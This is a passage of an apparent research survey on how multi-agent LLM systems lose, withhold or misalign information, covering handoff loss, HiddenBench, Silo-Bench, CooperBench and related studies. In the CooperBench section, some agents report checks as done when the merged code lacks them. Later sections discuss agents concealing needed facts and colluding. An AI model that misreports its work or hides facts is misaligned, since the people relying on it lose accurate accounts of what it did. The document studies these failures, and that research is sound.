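I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the export example, X is what the client wants, Y is the lead's context and Z is the brief. If the client was equally likely to want the Leeds customers in or out, page 31 supplies one bit of information. The half-page brief would have been the same either way, so it supplies none of that information. Agents that see only the brief can't recover the missing bit by rewriting or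 discussing the brief.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies this to agents' messages. An agent with the full context could always write the brief itself and then do whatever the receiver would have done with it, so its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than the receiver's.

That result no longer applies if the receiver has another source of information. A coder that can open the specification or question the client isn't limited to what the brief contains, though doing so takes effort. *Handoff Debt* (2026) uses its title as a name for the extra work a coding agent does when it takes over an unfinished task with an insufficient handoff, such as repeating file inspections or checks that its predecessor had already done. The agent may still complete the task, in which case the lost information only adds time and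 tokens.

The inequality also concerns the best possible use of a text, and real models fall short of that, especially when the context is long or noisy. A shorter brief can therefore lead to a better answer even if it contains less information, as it can for Anthropic's customer-support agent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the trade-off between errors from a long context and errors from starting with a summary.

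Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a pipeline of agents on questions that require several linked facts. With up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each design, the single agent answered 41.8% correctly and the pipeline 37.9%, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. They then damaged the context given to one of the models. The pipeline overtook the single agent when they masked 70% of the context's tokens or replaced them with random ones, but not when they added irrelevant sentences. *PACE* (2026) notes that the single agent's advantage also depends on giving both designs the same reasoning budget, and that a task may need separate contexts or parallel tools anyway.

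### Long chains

Small losses accumulate quickly over several handoffs. Suppose a job has ten constraints and goes through three handoffs, and each constraint has a 0.95 probability of surviving each handoff. If the losses are independent, the probability that all ten constraints reach the last agent is 0.95^(10 × 3) = 0.95^30, or about 0.21.

| Probability that a constraint survives one handoff | Average number left after three handoffs | Probability that all ten are left |
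| -: | -: | -: |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 8.6 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 7.3 | 0.04 |

At 0.95, the last agent's brief is missing at least one of the ten constraints almost four times out of five. The brief may look nearly complete, because it contains between eight and nine of them on average.

Independence means that losing one constraint doesn't change the chance of losing another. In practice, a sender may drop a whole paragraph at once. If the ten constraints always survived or disappeared together, the chance of keeping them all would be 0.95^3, or about 0.86. The constraints also won't all have the same survival rate, as the coding sessions showed for instructions about what to leave alone.

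*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured information loss in real chains of agents. The agents explored 56 small text worlds with hidden rules, such as a machine whose lamps show how to set its dials. Each world allowed eight attempts, scored from 0 to 5. In the basic chain, a new agent made each attempt and then left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Even the weakest model tested succeeded nearly every time when the designers gave it a note of that length, so 300 characters was enough to state all the rules.

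Liu compared this chain with three alternatives. These are the average scores of one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, over the last four attempts in the ten worlds where it lost most:

| What the agent had from earlier attempts | Score |
| :- | -: |
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record, read by a new agent | 4.29 |
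| Its own memory of every attempt | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record scored as well as one that had made every attempt itself, so changing agents did not lower the score. Compressing the record once lowered the score somewhat, and compressing it repeatedly lowered it much more. These results come from ten worlds that Liu chose because the losses there were largest, so they probably exaggerate the effect. Across all 56 worlds, basing each note on the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or about 61%.

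The chains were fairly good at preserving what an agent had already worked out. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time, a little below the lowest row of the survival table. But when a note lacked a fact, the next one supplied it only 14% of the time. Liu attributes this to agents writing down conclusions and leaving out observations they can't yet interpret. The next agent then can't combine those observations with its own, although together they might have revealed the rule. This differs from the problem in the Leeds export, where the lead had the rule in plain words.

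Telling agents to record their evidence, or to keep a structured list of confirmed and open points, barely helped. But raising the limit on notes to 1,500 characters increased the score from 1.65 to 3.83 in the same ten worlds, perhaps because the notes then had room for raw observations.

All six models that Liu tested did worse in a chain than alone. After eight agents, a chain had typically got about as far as a single agent had after four attempts. Stronger models lost little in easy worlds but still lost a good deal in worlds they could only just work out, so better models may only move the problem to harder tasks.

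Liu recommends keeping the raw record and giving it to whichever agent writes the next summary, but not every model can make good use of a long record. In each model's ten worst worlds, providing the raw record recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

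## Why do agents fail to share or use what only one of them knows?

When agents discuss a problem together, each may hold a fact the others lack, and often nobody tells them who knows what. Unlike in a handoff, where a sender who knows more passes a message one way, each agent can speak to all the others. Private facts still get lost, sometimes because the agent that holds one never mentions it and sometimes because the others hear it but don't use it.

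### The evacuation task

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, study this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions. In one of them, four agents play village leaders who must choose where to evacuate. They can cross a bridge to West City, drive through a tunnel to East Town, or take a driveway or walking trails up North Hill. All four receive the same seven facts, including that West City's hotels are ready with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. On these facts, either town looks better than the hill. But each agent also has one private fact:

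| Agent | Private fact | What follows when the agents combine them |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | With agent 2's fact: the bridge will flood |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | With agent 1's fact: the bridge will flood |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | With agent 4's fact: the tunnel is blocked |
| 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck | With agent 3's fact: the tunnel is blocked |

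The four facts together rule out both towns, and cars can still reach North Hill by the driveway. No single fact is enough to settle the choice, and an agent that knows only that the river is still below the bridge might even count that in West City's favour. The design comes from experiments in social psychology. According to *Consilience* (2026), human groups in those experiments talked more about facts they all had than about facts only one member had.

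The instructions don't tell the agents that their information differs. They also limit each message to one or two sentences, so an agent with eight facts has to choose which to mention. After the discussion every agent votes, and the score is the share that pick the right option.

Across 15 models, groups scored 30.1% when the facts were split among their agents, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%. The groups did no better than random guessing among the three options, which would score about 33%. This was because the facts known to every agent had misled them from the start. Before discussion, agents scored between 8% and 22%, depending on the model. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion, compared with 98.1% when it had all the facts.

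These numbers don't estimate how often ordinary teams fail. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually got right when they had all the facts and wrong when each had only its own. The newest closed models they tested were from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, so the scores may also understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

Larger groups generally did worse, here with GPT-4.1:

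| Agents in the group | Tasks | Score before discussion | Score after discussion |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Each of the larger group sizes has only five tasks. The new tasks also give every agent a private fact that the group needs, so a group of seven must combine seven facts. The decline may come from the number of facts as much as from the number of agents.

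Li and colleagues also tried different instructions with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks, where its usual score was 23.3%. Telling the agents to cooperate made little difference. Telling them that their information differed raised the score to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still well below the 73.3% the model scored with all the facts. The limit of one or two sentences may have made the instruction to share everything harder to follow. Extending the discussion from 15 rounds to 20 lowered the score to 13.3%. Telling one of the four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's score to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

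### Do the facts fail to come out, or do agents fail to combine them?

On 18 tasks, Li and colleagues removed the agents' choice about what to share by attaching everything each agent knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could combine the facts well once they had them. Adding a "secretary" agent that summarized each round raised GPT-4.1's score only to 24.1%, because a summary can't include a fact that no agent has mentioned.

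Builders can't always force agents to disclose everything, because real contexts may hold thousands of facts. A short protocol did nearly as well as forced full disclosure. For two rounds, each agent states one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% with this protocol, even though nobody told the agents that their information differed. The protocol probably works because it makes agents state facts before they have settled on an answer.

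The size of these gains is less certain than the final scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55.0% on all 65 tasks but 17.3% on these 18, so these 18 left unusually large room for improvement.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes a milder form of forced disclosure for HiddenBench tasks. Agents choose which facts to forward, but a tool copies each one word for word, and the harness rejects any line that isn't one of the task's facts.

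### Why a decisive fact can look unimportant

An agent may leave out a fact that only it knows because the fact doesn't seem to change anything on its own. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the customer received. If both types are equally likely, each agent can only say that there is a 50% chance of a match. The agents learn nothing from exchanging those estimates, and would have to share the connector types themselves to find out whether they match.

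Chu and Shen measure what agents lose when they exchange estimates in place of observations:

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

Y is the correct answer, S is what all the agents know, U is everything they have privately observed, P is the set of probabilities they report, and H is the uncertainty that remains about Y. In the connector example, one bit of uncertainty remains after the agents exchange estimates, and none remains after they exchange types. Exchanging estimates instead of types therefore loses one bit, which is all the agents could have learned.

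In a test on 60 orders with several requirements each, combining the agents' probability estimates by the best available formula gave the right verdict on 44, while forwarding the underlying details to one reader gave the right verdict on all 60. The two Qwen models had estimated their own probabilities exactly, so their reasoning did not cause the errors.

Messages in HiddenBench also often give a conclusion without the evidence for it, such as "I agree—let's choose East Town", which Li and colleagues quote. Agents using the better models commented when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew.

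Asking helps most when the agent that holds the information can't tell what the others need. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had an error code and another had the manual. When the agent with the manual didn't know the code and had to send as much of the manual as would fit in 64 tokens, the team answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the agent with the code sent it first, the team answered all 100 correctly. If the agent with the manual already knew the code, asking made no difference. The agents in the evacuation task are worse off because they don't know there is anything to ask about.

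### When agents know that the data is split

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite problem. They divided the data for 30 computing tasks equally among 2 to 100 agents and ran 1,620 experiments with three open-weight models. The easiest tasks include finding the largest number in a list, and the hardest include sorting the whole list. The average success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

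The agents exchanged data readily. When they had to find the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which collected the results. This is close to the ideal arrangement. Nobody had assigned that agent the role, although the prompts hinted at such strategies.

Success here means the share of agents that submit exactly the right answer. A second score, partial correctness, gives credit for close answers, and on the easiest tasks it is the share of agents whose answers fall within a set tolerance. On these tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% for partial correctness and 62.0% for success. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents had nearly all the information but failed to combine it. That is probably true of some runs, but an agent that lacked one part of a list could also come close to the right average or count.

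The logs give more direct evidence. The most common failure, in 37.2% of the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, was that an agent submitted its answer before it had heard from enough of the others. In one run with 100 agents, an agent answered after contacting only 28. In 29.9% of the runs, the agents submitted different answers, and in 28.6%, an agent received all the data but still computed the wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. These categories overlap, but the most common one is a failure to gather information, so poor reasoning does not explain all of Silo-Bench's failures.

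Larger teams also had more data to process, which made the tasks harder even for a single agent that had all of it. On hard 50-agent tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data succeeded only 26.7% of the time, while the teams of 50 never succeeded.

The agents communicated in one of three ways, and the best one depended on the model:

| Average success rate | Messages to everyone | Messages to chosen agents | Shared files |
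| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.4% | 38.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 4.5% | 10.5% | 9.5% |

The shared files came second for two of the three models and last for DeepSeek-V3.1, though Liu and colleagues describe them as underperforming in most cases. Liu and colleagues ran each configuration once per task, so small differences may be due to chance. A shared file makes a fact available to every agent, but each agent still has to open the file and work out what the fact means for its own answer.

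### Reconciling the two studies

Agents in HiddenBench fail to share facts but combine them well once they have them, whereas agents in Silo-Bench share readily but often combine facts badly. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Silo-Bench's prompt states that no single agent has enough information to solve the task, and an agent with part of a list can see that its numbers matter. HiddenBench's prompt doesn't say this, and its agents' private facts look minor. Combining the facts is also much easier in HiddenBench. Choosing the hill takes a few steps of reasoning once all four facts are shared, while sorting a list split among 50 agents in Silo-Bench takes a great many.

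Telling agents that their information differs doesn't fully solve the problem, as the 36.7% score shows. They also have to recognise which facts matter and use them correctly.

Chu and Shen isolated that last step. They gave a reader agent a complete table of 1,024 entries, and it answered 22 of 25 questions about the table correctly. With a reasoning limit eight times as high, it answered all 25. More reasoning can therefore fix some failures to use information.

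Both benchmarks score only the answer to the question at hand, and a team can get that right without pooling most of what it knows. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the facts of medical cases and disasters among several agents, then scored both the team's answer and its shared record of the facts. Even when every fact was reliable, the teams scored about 34% lower on the record than a system with the complete information, but only 7% to 12% lower on answers. The first question may need just a few of the facts, so the loss goes unnoticed until a later question needs the rest. Newer models don't remove the gap. With some false evidence added, GPT-5 answered 86.2% of one set of medical questions correctly but scored 33.2% for the record.

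### Building from three partial views

In a building game, sharing private information can also mislead a team. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) has three "directors" instruct a "builder" to assemble a structure of coloured blocks on a three-by-three grid. Each director sees one wall of the finished structure. The builder sees only the blocks already in place and the directors' messages, and makes one move per turn for 20 turns. A block two cells wide can look like a one-cell block to a director who sees only its end, so the directors' honest descriptions can conflict.

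Nath and colleagues tested 15 models as directors, always with GPT-4o mini as the builder:

| | Seven proprietary models | Eight open-weight models |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Correct private reasoning about the blocks | 0.829 | 0.658 |
| Quality of the individual messages | 0.642 | 0.502 |
| Progress towards the target structure | 0.387 | 0.525 |

The proprietary models reasoned better and wrote better messages, but their teams generally built less. Gemini 3 Flash made the most progress of any model, at 0.675, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.285, less than half the 0.631 of the small Mistral-7B.

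Nath and colleagues trace this to requests to remove blocks. Directors that used their own view more tended to ask the builder to remove more blocks. Three directors could each want a different block removed, and each removal used up a turn. The gap between the removals directors requested and those the board needed accounted for about 61% of the variation in progress among the models.

That correlation rests on 15 models, and removals are a serious setback in a game that ends after 20 moves. The builder was also an older, weaker model, which may have struggled with detailed instructions. But the explanation fits another result. Individual messages were of about the same quality whether or not the builder then made a correct move. The difference was in whether the messages together gave it enough information to identify one. A director can describe its wall accurately and still leave the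 builder with three instructions that don't fit together.

### Training agents to share

If agents don't share facts by default, developers might train them to. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, did this with a simple game. A table rates four options on five attributes, each with a score of −1, 0 or 1, and the team has to find the option with the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings. Since the software knows exactly what each agent has seen or heard, it can calculate how likely the correct option should look to that agent. It adds these up into a measure called team surprisal:

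Φ = −Σ log₂ P(*y* | *K*ᵢ)

*K*ᵢ is agent *i*'s information, *y* is the correct option, and the sum runs over all agents. The more a message lowers Φ, the larger its reward. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, Φ falls by two bits. Repeating what everyone knows earns nothing, and neither does a lucky guess. An agent can also earn a reward for asking a useful question, whether or not it gets a reply, and for using what it has heard in its own answer.

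Chen and colleagues trained three small open-weight models this way and tested them on seven other collaboration tasks. Each model's average score rose on all seven. On HiddenBench and Silo-Bench the results were:

| Before → after training | HiddenBench score | Silo-Bench score | Private facts stated in HiddenBench |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 75.0% | 63.5% → 68.9% | 68.5% → 74.3% |
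| Qwen3-4B | 64.6% → 71.9% | 67.0% → 73.8% | 24.5% → 33.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.9% → 40.0% | 33.3% → 39.0% | 9.9% → 15.3% |

In one HiddenBench task, the agents had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies. Before training, two agents never mentioned that one site's generator was destroyed and that another site was the only one with a full staff. The group chose a third site, which had lost half its roof. After training, the agents mentioned both facts in the first round, and all four chose correctly.

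More disclosure can't fully explain the higher scores, because before training, Qwen3-4B stated far fewer private facts than Qwen3-8B and scored just as well. The disclosure figure may also be too low in places, since a fact counts as stated only if a message contains at least 60% of the fact's main words. Rewarding only the team's final result during training usually produced smaller gains for the same models in the same game, which supports rewarding individual messages.

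These HiddenBench scores aren't comparable with the original 30.1%, because Chen and colleagues used five rounds of discussion, let the agents reason at length before their final answers, and decided the result by majority vote. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% under these rules, which suggests that the original figure depends a good deal on how the discussion is run.

### Why withholding looks rare in one count and common in another

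Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini label conversations from three of their tasks with MAST's failure modes. After training, agents ignored another agent's input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%, and went ahead without needed clarification in 32.0%, down from 36.4%. Withholding barely changed, appearing in 18.5% of conversations before training and 18.7% after. This can happen even though agents disclosed more, because one missing fact may be enough for the label. For example, a group that used to state two of its four private facts and now states three could still be labeled as withholding.

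The original MAST figure for withholding, 0.85%, is a share of recorded failures, not of conversations. Before training, withholding occurred in 18.5% of these conversations, which averaged 3.29 types of failure each. It therefore made up about 5.6% of recorded failures (0.185 / 3.29), compared with 0.85% in MAST.

The remaining difference, a factor of six to seven, probably comes mainly from the tasks. Two of the three tasks give agents private facts that the team needs, so agents always have something to withhold and a judge can identify it. MAST's traces come mostly from general-purpose systems whose tasks weren't built that way. The models and the judge also differ. Neither percentage measures how often agents withhold information in general.

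### Unshared and concealed information

These results can be explained without assuming that an agent decided to keep something back, which the word "withholding" would suggest. Information is *unshared* if an agent has it and doesn't pass it on, for whatever reason. It is *concealed* if the agent recognises that the others need it and still keeps it from them. In the Leeds example, the rule was unshared because the lead agent left it out of its brief, but the agent had no motive to hide it.

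HiddenBench, Silo-Bench and CRAFT provide little evidence about concealment, because their agents share a goal and have no reason to hide anything. HiddenBench's results also suggest that its agents weren't trying to keep secrets, since scores rose when the agents learned that their information differed, and rose further when they were instructed to share it.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) studies agents that have a private answer and a public one, where neighbours see only the public one. According to its title, discussion helps less when agents keep their disagreement to themselves. An agent that publicly agrees with a group it privately thinks is wrong has hidden something relevant, though it may be conforming rather than trying to mislead.

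*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy of failures among agents with private information, places MAST's withholding under the heading "private state in the conversation" and lists collusion, which has no counterpart in MAST, as a separate failure. The separation is useful because the remedies differ. An exchange protocol can bring out a fact that an agent overlooked, but an agent that wanted to hide that fact could follow the same protocol and share a different fact.

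To show that an agent concealed a fact, a researcher would need evidence that the agent knew the fact mattered. CRAFT could help because it records each director's private reasoning separately from its public message. If an agent wrote in its private reasoning that a colleague needed a fact, then left that fact out of its message, that would be much stronger evidence of concealment than the omission alone.

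## What happens when agents work from conflicting assumptions?

Instructions often leave something open that nobody has decided. This differs from the Leeds example, where the lead agent had the missing rule, and from the village example, where the leaders had all the facts they needed between them. A single agent can fill a gap in the instructions and then stick to its choice. If two agents fill the same gap separately, they may choose differently, and the parts they build may not fit together even if each is sound.

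### Pounds and pence

Suppose the chain of shops wants to send a voucher to every customer who has spent at least £100. A lead agent asks one agent to record how much each customer spends and another to decide who gets a voucher. In its briefs, the lead agent tells both that the amount goes in a field called `total_spent`, but it doesn't specify the unit.

```python
# Agent A: records what a customer has spent
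def make_record(prices):
    return {"total_spent": sum(prices)}

assert make_record([450, 800]) == {"total_spent": 1250}

# Agent B: decides who gets a voucher
def gets_voucher(record):
    return record["total_spent"] >= 100

assert gets_voucher({"total_spent": 120.00})
assert not gets_voucher({"total_spent": 12.50})
```

Agent A works in pence, as programmers often do to avoid rounding errors, and agent B works in pounds. Their tests, the lines that begin with `assert`, all pass because each agent's tests assume the same unit as its code. In the finished program, a customer who has spent £12.50 has a total of 1250. That is more than 100, so the customer gets a voucher, as does everyone else who has spent at least £1.

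A test that fed agent A's output into agent B's function would have exposed the mistake, but neither agent had the other's code. With three or more parts, even testing every pair can miss a contradiction in the whole. Here, either unit would have worked if both agents had used it, whereas the Leeds rule has a right answer that someone needs to find out.

### Cognition's argument and the replies

The 2025 essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents" by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses this problem to argue against multi-agent systems in general. Cognition co-founder Walden Yan explained the reasoning in an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario, and another draws a bird from a different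 game.

Yan argues that an agent's actions carry implicit decisions that every other agent needs to know about, so agents should share their full traces, including the files they read and the answers they received, rather than just a message describing each one's part. A trace would show agent B that agent A had chosen pence. But it can't help if both agents choose at the same time, because neither decision is in a trace yet. Yan therefore prefers agents to work in sequence, each with full knowledge of what the last one did.

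The drawback is that the context keeps growing, so Cognition trained a model to compress it. Kellogg (2025) objected in *The Case Against Multi-Agents* that this model is a second agent. The objection has some merit, since compressing the history can lose details, as a handoff between agents can.

Cosine, a competing seller of coding agents, called the Flappy Bird example a straw man. According to Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents*, real systems have an orchestrator that tracks the whole task and keeps the subagents aligned. A lead agent could write "in pence" in both briefs, but it would have to foresee that the unit mattered, and a large program involves many such choices.

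Other replies accept Cognition's argument only for some kinds of work. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, pointed out that reading is easier to divide than writing, according to a summary in Plushcap's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*. Anthropic's research system, for example, has subagents that mostly search and report. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that such subagents don't change a shared environment, whereas coding agents that edit the same files can interfere with one another.

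Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, draws the boundary slightly differently, by whether the pieces involve decisions that depend on each other. Finding the board members of every IT company in the S&P 500 takes about a hundred searches, and none depends on the others' results. The parts of Flappy Bird have to match in style and scale, even if every agent has the full task. This test seems better because reading can involve dependent decisions too. If two agents look up companies' revenue and one uses calendar years while the other uses financial years, the lead agent will add up figures that cover different periods.

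Cognition has since revised its position. In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced Yan's article "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working", which argues that a narrower class of systems now works. In these systems, several agents contribute intelligence but writes stay "single-threaded", meaning only one agent makes changes at a time. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarizes the three patterns Cognition uses: a separate reviewer, a stronger model that the main agent can consult, and a manager that delegates to other agents.

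The manager doesn't fit the single-threaded rule very neatly, because several agents write code at once and only the division of the task and the final assembly happen in one place. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a coordinating Devin that assigns pieces of a task to other Devins, which work in parallel on separate virtual machines, and then resolves any conflicts. Cognition also tried letting Devins message one another freely, but found that this became chaotic and that isolated workers under one manager were more practical, according to *The Age of Async Agents*, a Latent Space podcast with Yan. ZenML lists a remaining problem, which is how one worker can pass on a discovery that should change what the others are doing.

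### Pairs of coding agents against one

These companies argue mostly from their own products. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a controlled comparison, testing pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. Each task is to add two features to the same program. The features usually require changes to overlapping code, but they are compatible, which the researchers checked by writing code that implements both together.

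Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the program. The agents can message each other at any time. When they finish, software merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features. The task succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, one agent implements both features.

| Tasks solved, out of 652 | One agent | Two agents |
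| :- | -: | -: |
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Across the five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents. A single agent has the requirements for both features, and its work doesn't have to be merged with another agent's. The gap therefore measures the total effect of splitting the task, and conflicting assumptions account for only part of it.

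Pairs of agents that could message each other solved no more tasks than pairs that couldn't (17.1% on average, compared with 17.6%), even though they spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. For most models, messaging did reduce the number of merge conflicts. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% of other runs.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial from semantic coordination. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines, but not on what the code should do. In one case they successfully divided the line ranges but never discussed the values their code had to share. The prompt may have encouraged this. It included instructions to prevent merge conflicts and give exact line numbers, but much less guidance on agreeing on a design.

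The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down:

| Cause | Share of runs | Example |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Expectation | 42% | An agent hears its partner's plan and proceeds as if the partner's code won't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promises a check at certain lines and reports it done, but the merged code doesn't contain it |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner would prefer and gets no answer |

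In the largest group, the partner had already communicated the relevant information. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which agent A warned that the two branches would conflict if agent B added A's new data type to its own copy. Agent B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's type, and did so. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute, because models learn to distrust claims they can't check, and an agent can't check its partner's separate copy. They did not test this hypothesis.

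### Results with stronger models

The gap between single agents and pairs is smaller with newer models. In May 2026, the benchmark's project site, CooperBench (2026), reported that a single GPT-5.5 agent solved 56% of the tasks and a pair solved 51%. The pairs could now also fetch each other's code through git, the standard tool for tracking and merging changes, so the stronger model may not be the only reason the gap shrank.

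Sharing code also led to a new kind of failure. In 32% of the pairs, the two agents submitted identical changes because each had copied from the other until only one of the two features was left. In 72% of the pairs' failures, the merged code was too broken for any test to run. Most of the benchmark's failures were therefore ones a developer would notice at once, unlike the voucher mistake.

A lead and a member with a shared task list and scratchpad solved 61% of tasks, more than a single agent. The lead combined both features and reran the tests before submitting. The team took a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for the single agent. The team's advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because CooperBench (2026) found a difference of only two percentage points, which is within noise, in another comparison a few days later.

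In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. A single agent solved 26, ordinary pairs solved fewer, and pairs using the researchers' coordination system solved 28. They also excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. If those tasks are broken, all the earlier success rates are probably too low, for single agents as well as pairs.

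The results look different when only one agent can write. In TeamBench, where the executor alone edits the code, Kim and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored about two percentage points higher as a team than alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, gained 20 points. A few models lost some accuracy. TeamBench's tasks are too different from CooperBench's for a direct comparison, but the pattern fits Cognition's advice to keep writes in one place.

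### Why agents guess when they could ask

An agent can ask about an ambiguity only if it notices it. Agent B could have asked whether `total_spent` was in pounds or pence, but it probably had no reason to, because the £100 threshold in its brief made pounds look like the obvious reading.

Asking for clarification also requires someone to answer. In a live conversation, the user sees a wrong guess and corrects it within seconds. *I told a sub agent to check before committing* (2026), a developer's account of running agents unattended, points out that an agent working alone can settle an ambiguity and finish the job before anyone sees the choice. An ordinary subagent returns only a final message to its lead, so it usually has to stop work to ask anything. Training probably also discourages asking, since, as jxnl.co notes, developers typically train models to always provide an answer.

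Even when agents ask each other questions, it may not help them coordinate. In CooperBench, runs without merge conflicts had about two planning messages for every question, while runs with conflicts had 1.3. Khatua and colleagues conclude that questions are a symptom of coordination problems and don't fix them. That is plausible, but many of the questions went unanswered, so we can't tell from these runs how much timely replies would have helped.

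Cognition gave SWE-1.5, a small, fast model, a tool for consulting the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on problems that seemed tricky. According to ZenML, performance improved somewhat, but SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough at judging when to ask and what to ask about. Cognition's suggested remedies include requiring at least one consultation per task and always consulting on certain problems, such as merge conflicts. These rules don't depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. Cognition also found that broad questions such as "what should I do?" worked better than narrow ones, presumably because a narrow question already contains the agent's assumptions.

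Developers can also reward questions during training. Chen and colleagues did this with an information game, and afterwards agents went ahead without needed clarification slightly less often. But the game also rewarded useful statements, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding questions.

### Acting on something that has since changed

A correct assumption can also become wrong before an agent acts on it. Suppose agent A had originally stored `total_spent` in pounds, and agent B read A's code before writing its own. If A then switches to pence, B's code is wrong even though B checked the unit. B's context still contains the old version of the file, and nothing there marks it as out of date.

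Du and colleagues describe how this happens in larger projects. One agent changes a shared interface, the agreed way for one part of a program to use another, while a second agent updates a part that relies on the old interface and a third tests outdated code. Each makes progress, but the program breaks when someone combines their work. An agent's copy of the code can be hundreds of changes behind the main version. Khatua and colleagues also list work against an outdated interface as a symptom they found in CooperBench.

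Du and colleagues also mention an incident reported by the company Prime Intellect, in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code and suspected its subagents of interfering. It then told its research advisers to limit themselves to reading, which is much the same solution as Cognition's.

Agents can also declare what they intend to change before they start. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes software that checks whether the changes declared by parallel agents are compatible, and updates the declarations as the work develops. The paper describes a planned test on 30 CooperBench pairs, which had not been run at publication. Such declarations should help with overlapping edits, but they would catch the voucher mistake only if they specified what a shared field means as well as where it is.

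Du and colleagues built a system that lets agents turn repeated problems into standing rules. One rule requires an author and a reviewer to check any interface change against a written specification and up-to-date test results. To test whether such rules help agents that didn't make them, the researchers gave a set of rules to new teams working on different software. The teams' programs scored 25.4% for correct behaviour without the rules, 34.6% when the agents were given the rules as text, and 41.2% when the harness also built the rules into how it assigned and checked work.

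## Which errors is no agent in a position to notice?

Anyone who read both agents' code would have spotted the voucher mistake. Other errors stay hidden however carefully the agents compare what they know, because no agent has the fact that would reveal them. Agents also find some errors, or could easily find them, but leave them for someone else to deal with.

### When two situations look the same

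If only an email between two directors mentions the sale of the Leeds branch, and no agent sees that email, each agent's context is the same whether or not the chain has sold the branch. Apart from any randomness in the model, an agent's choice depends only on its context, so it will either include the Leeds customers in both cases or leave them out in both, and it will be wrong in one case.

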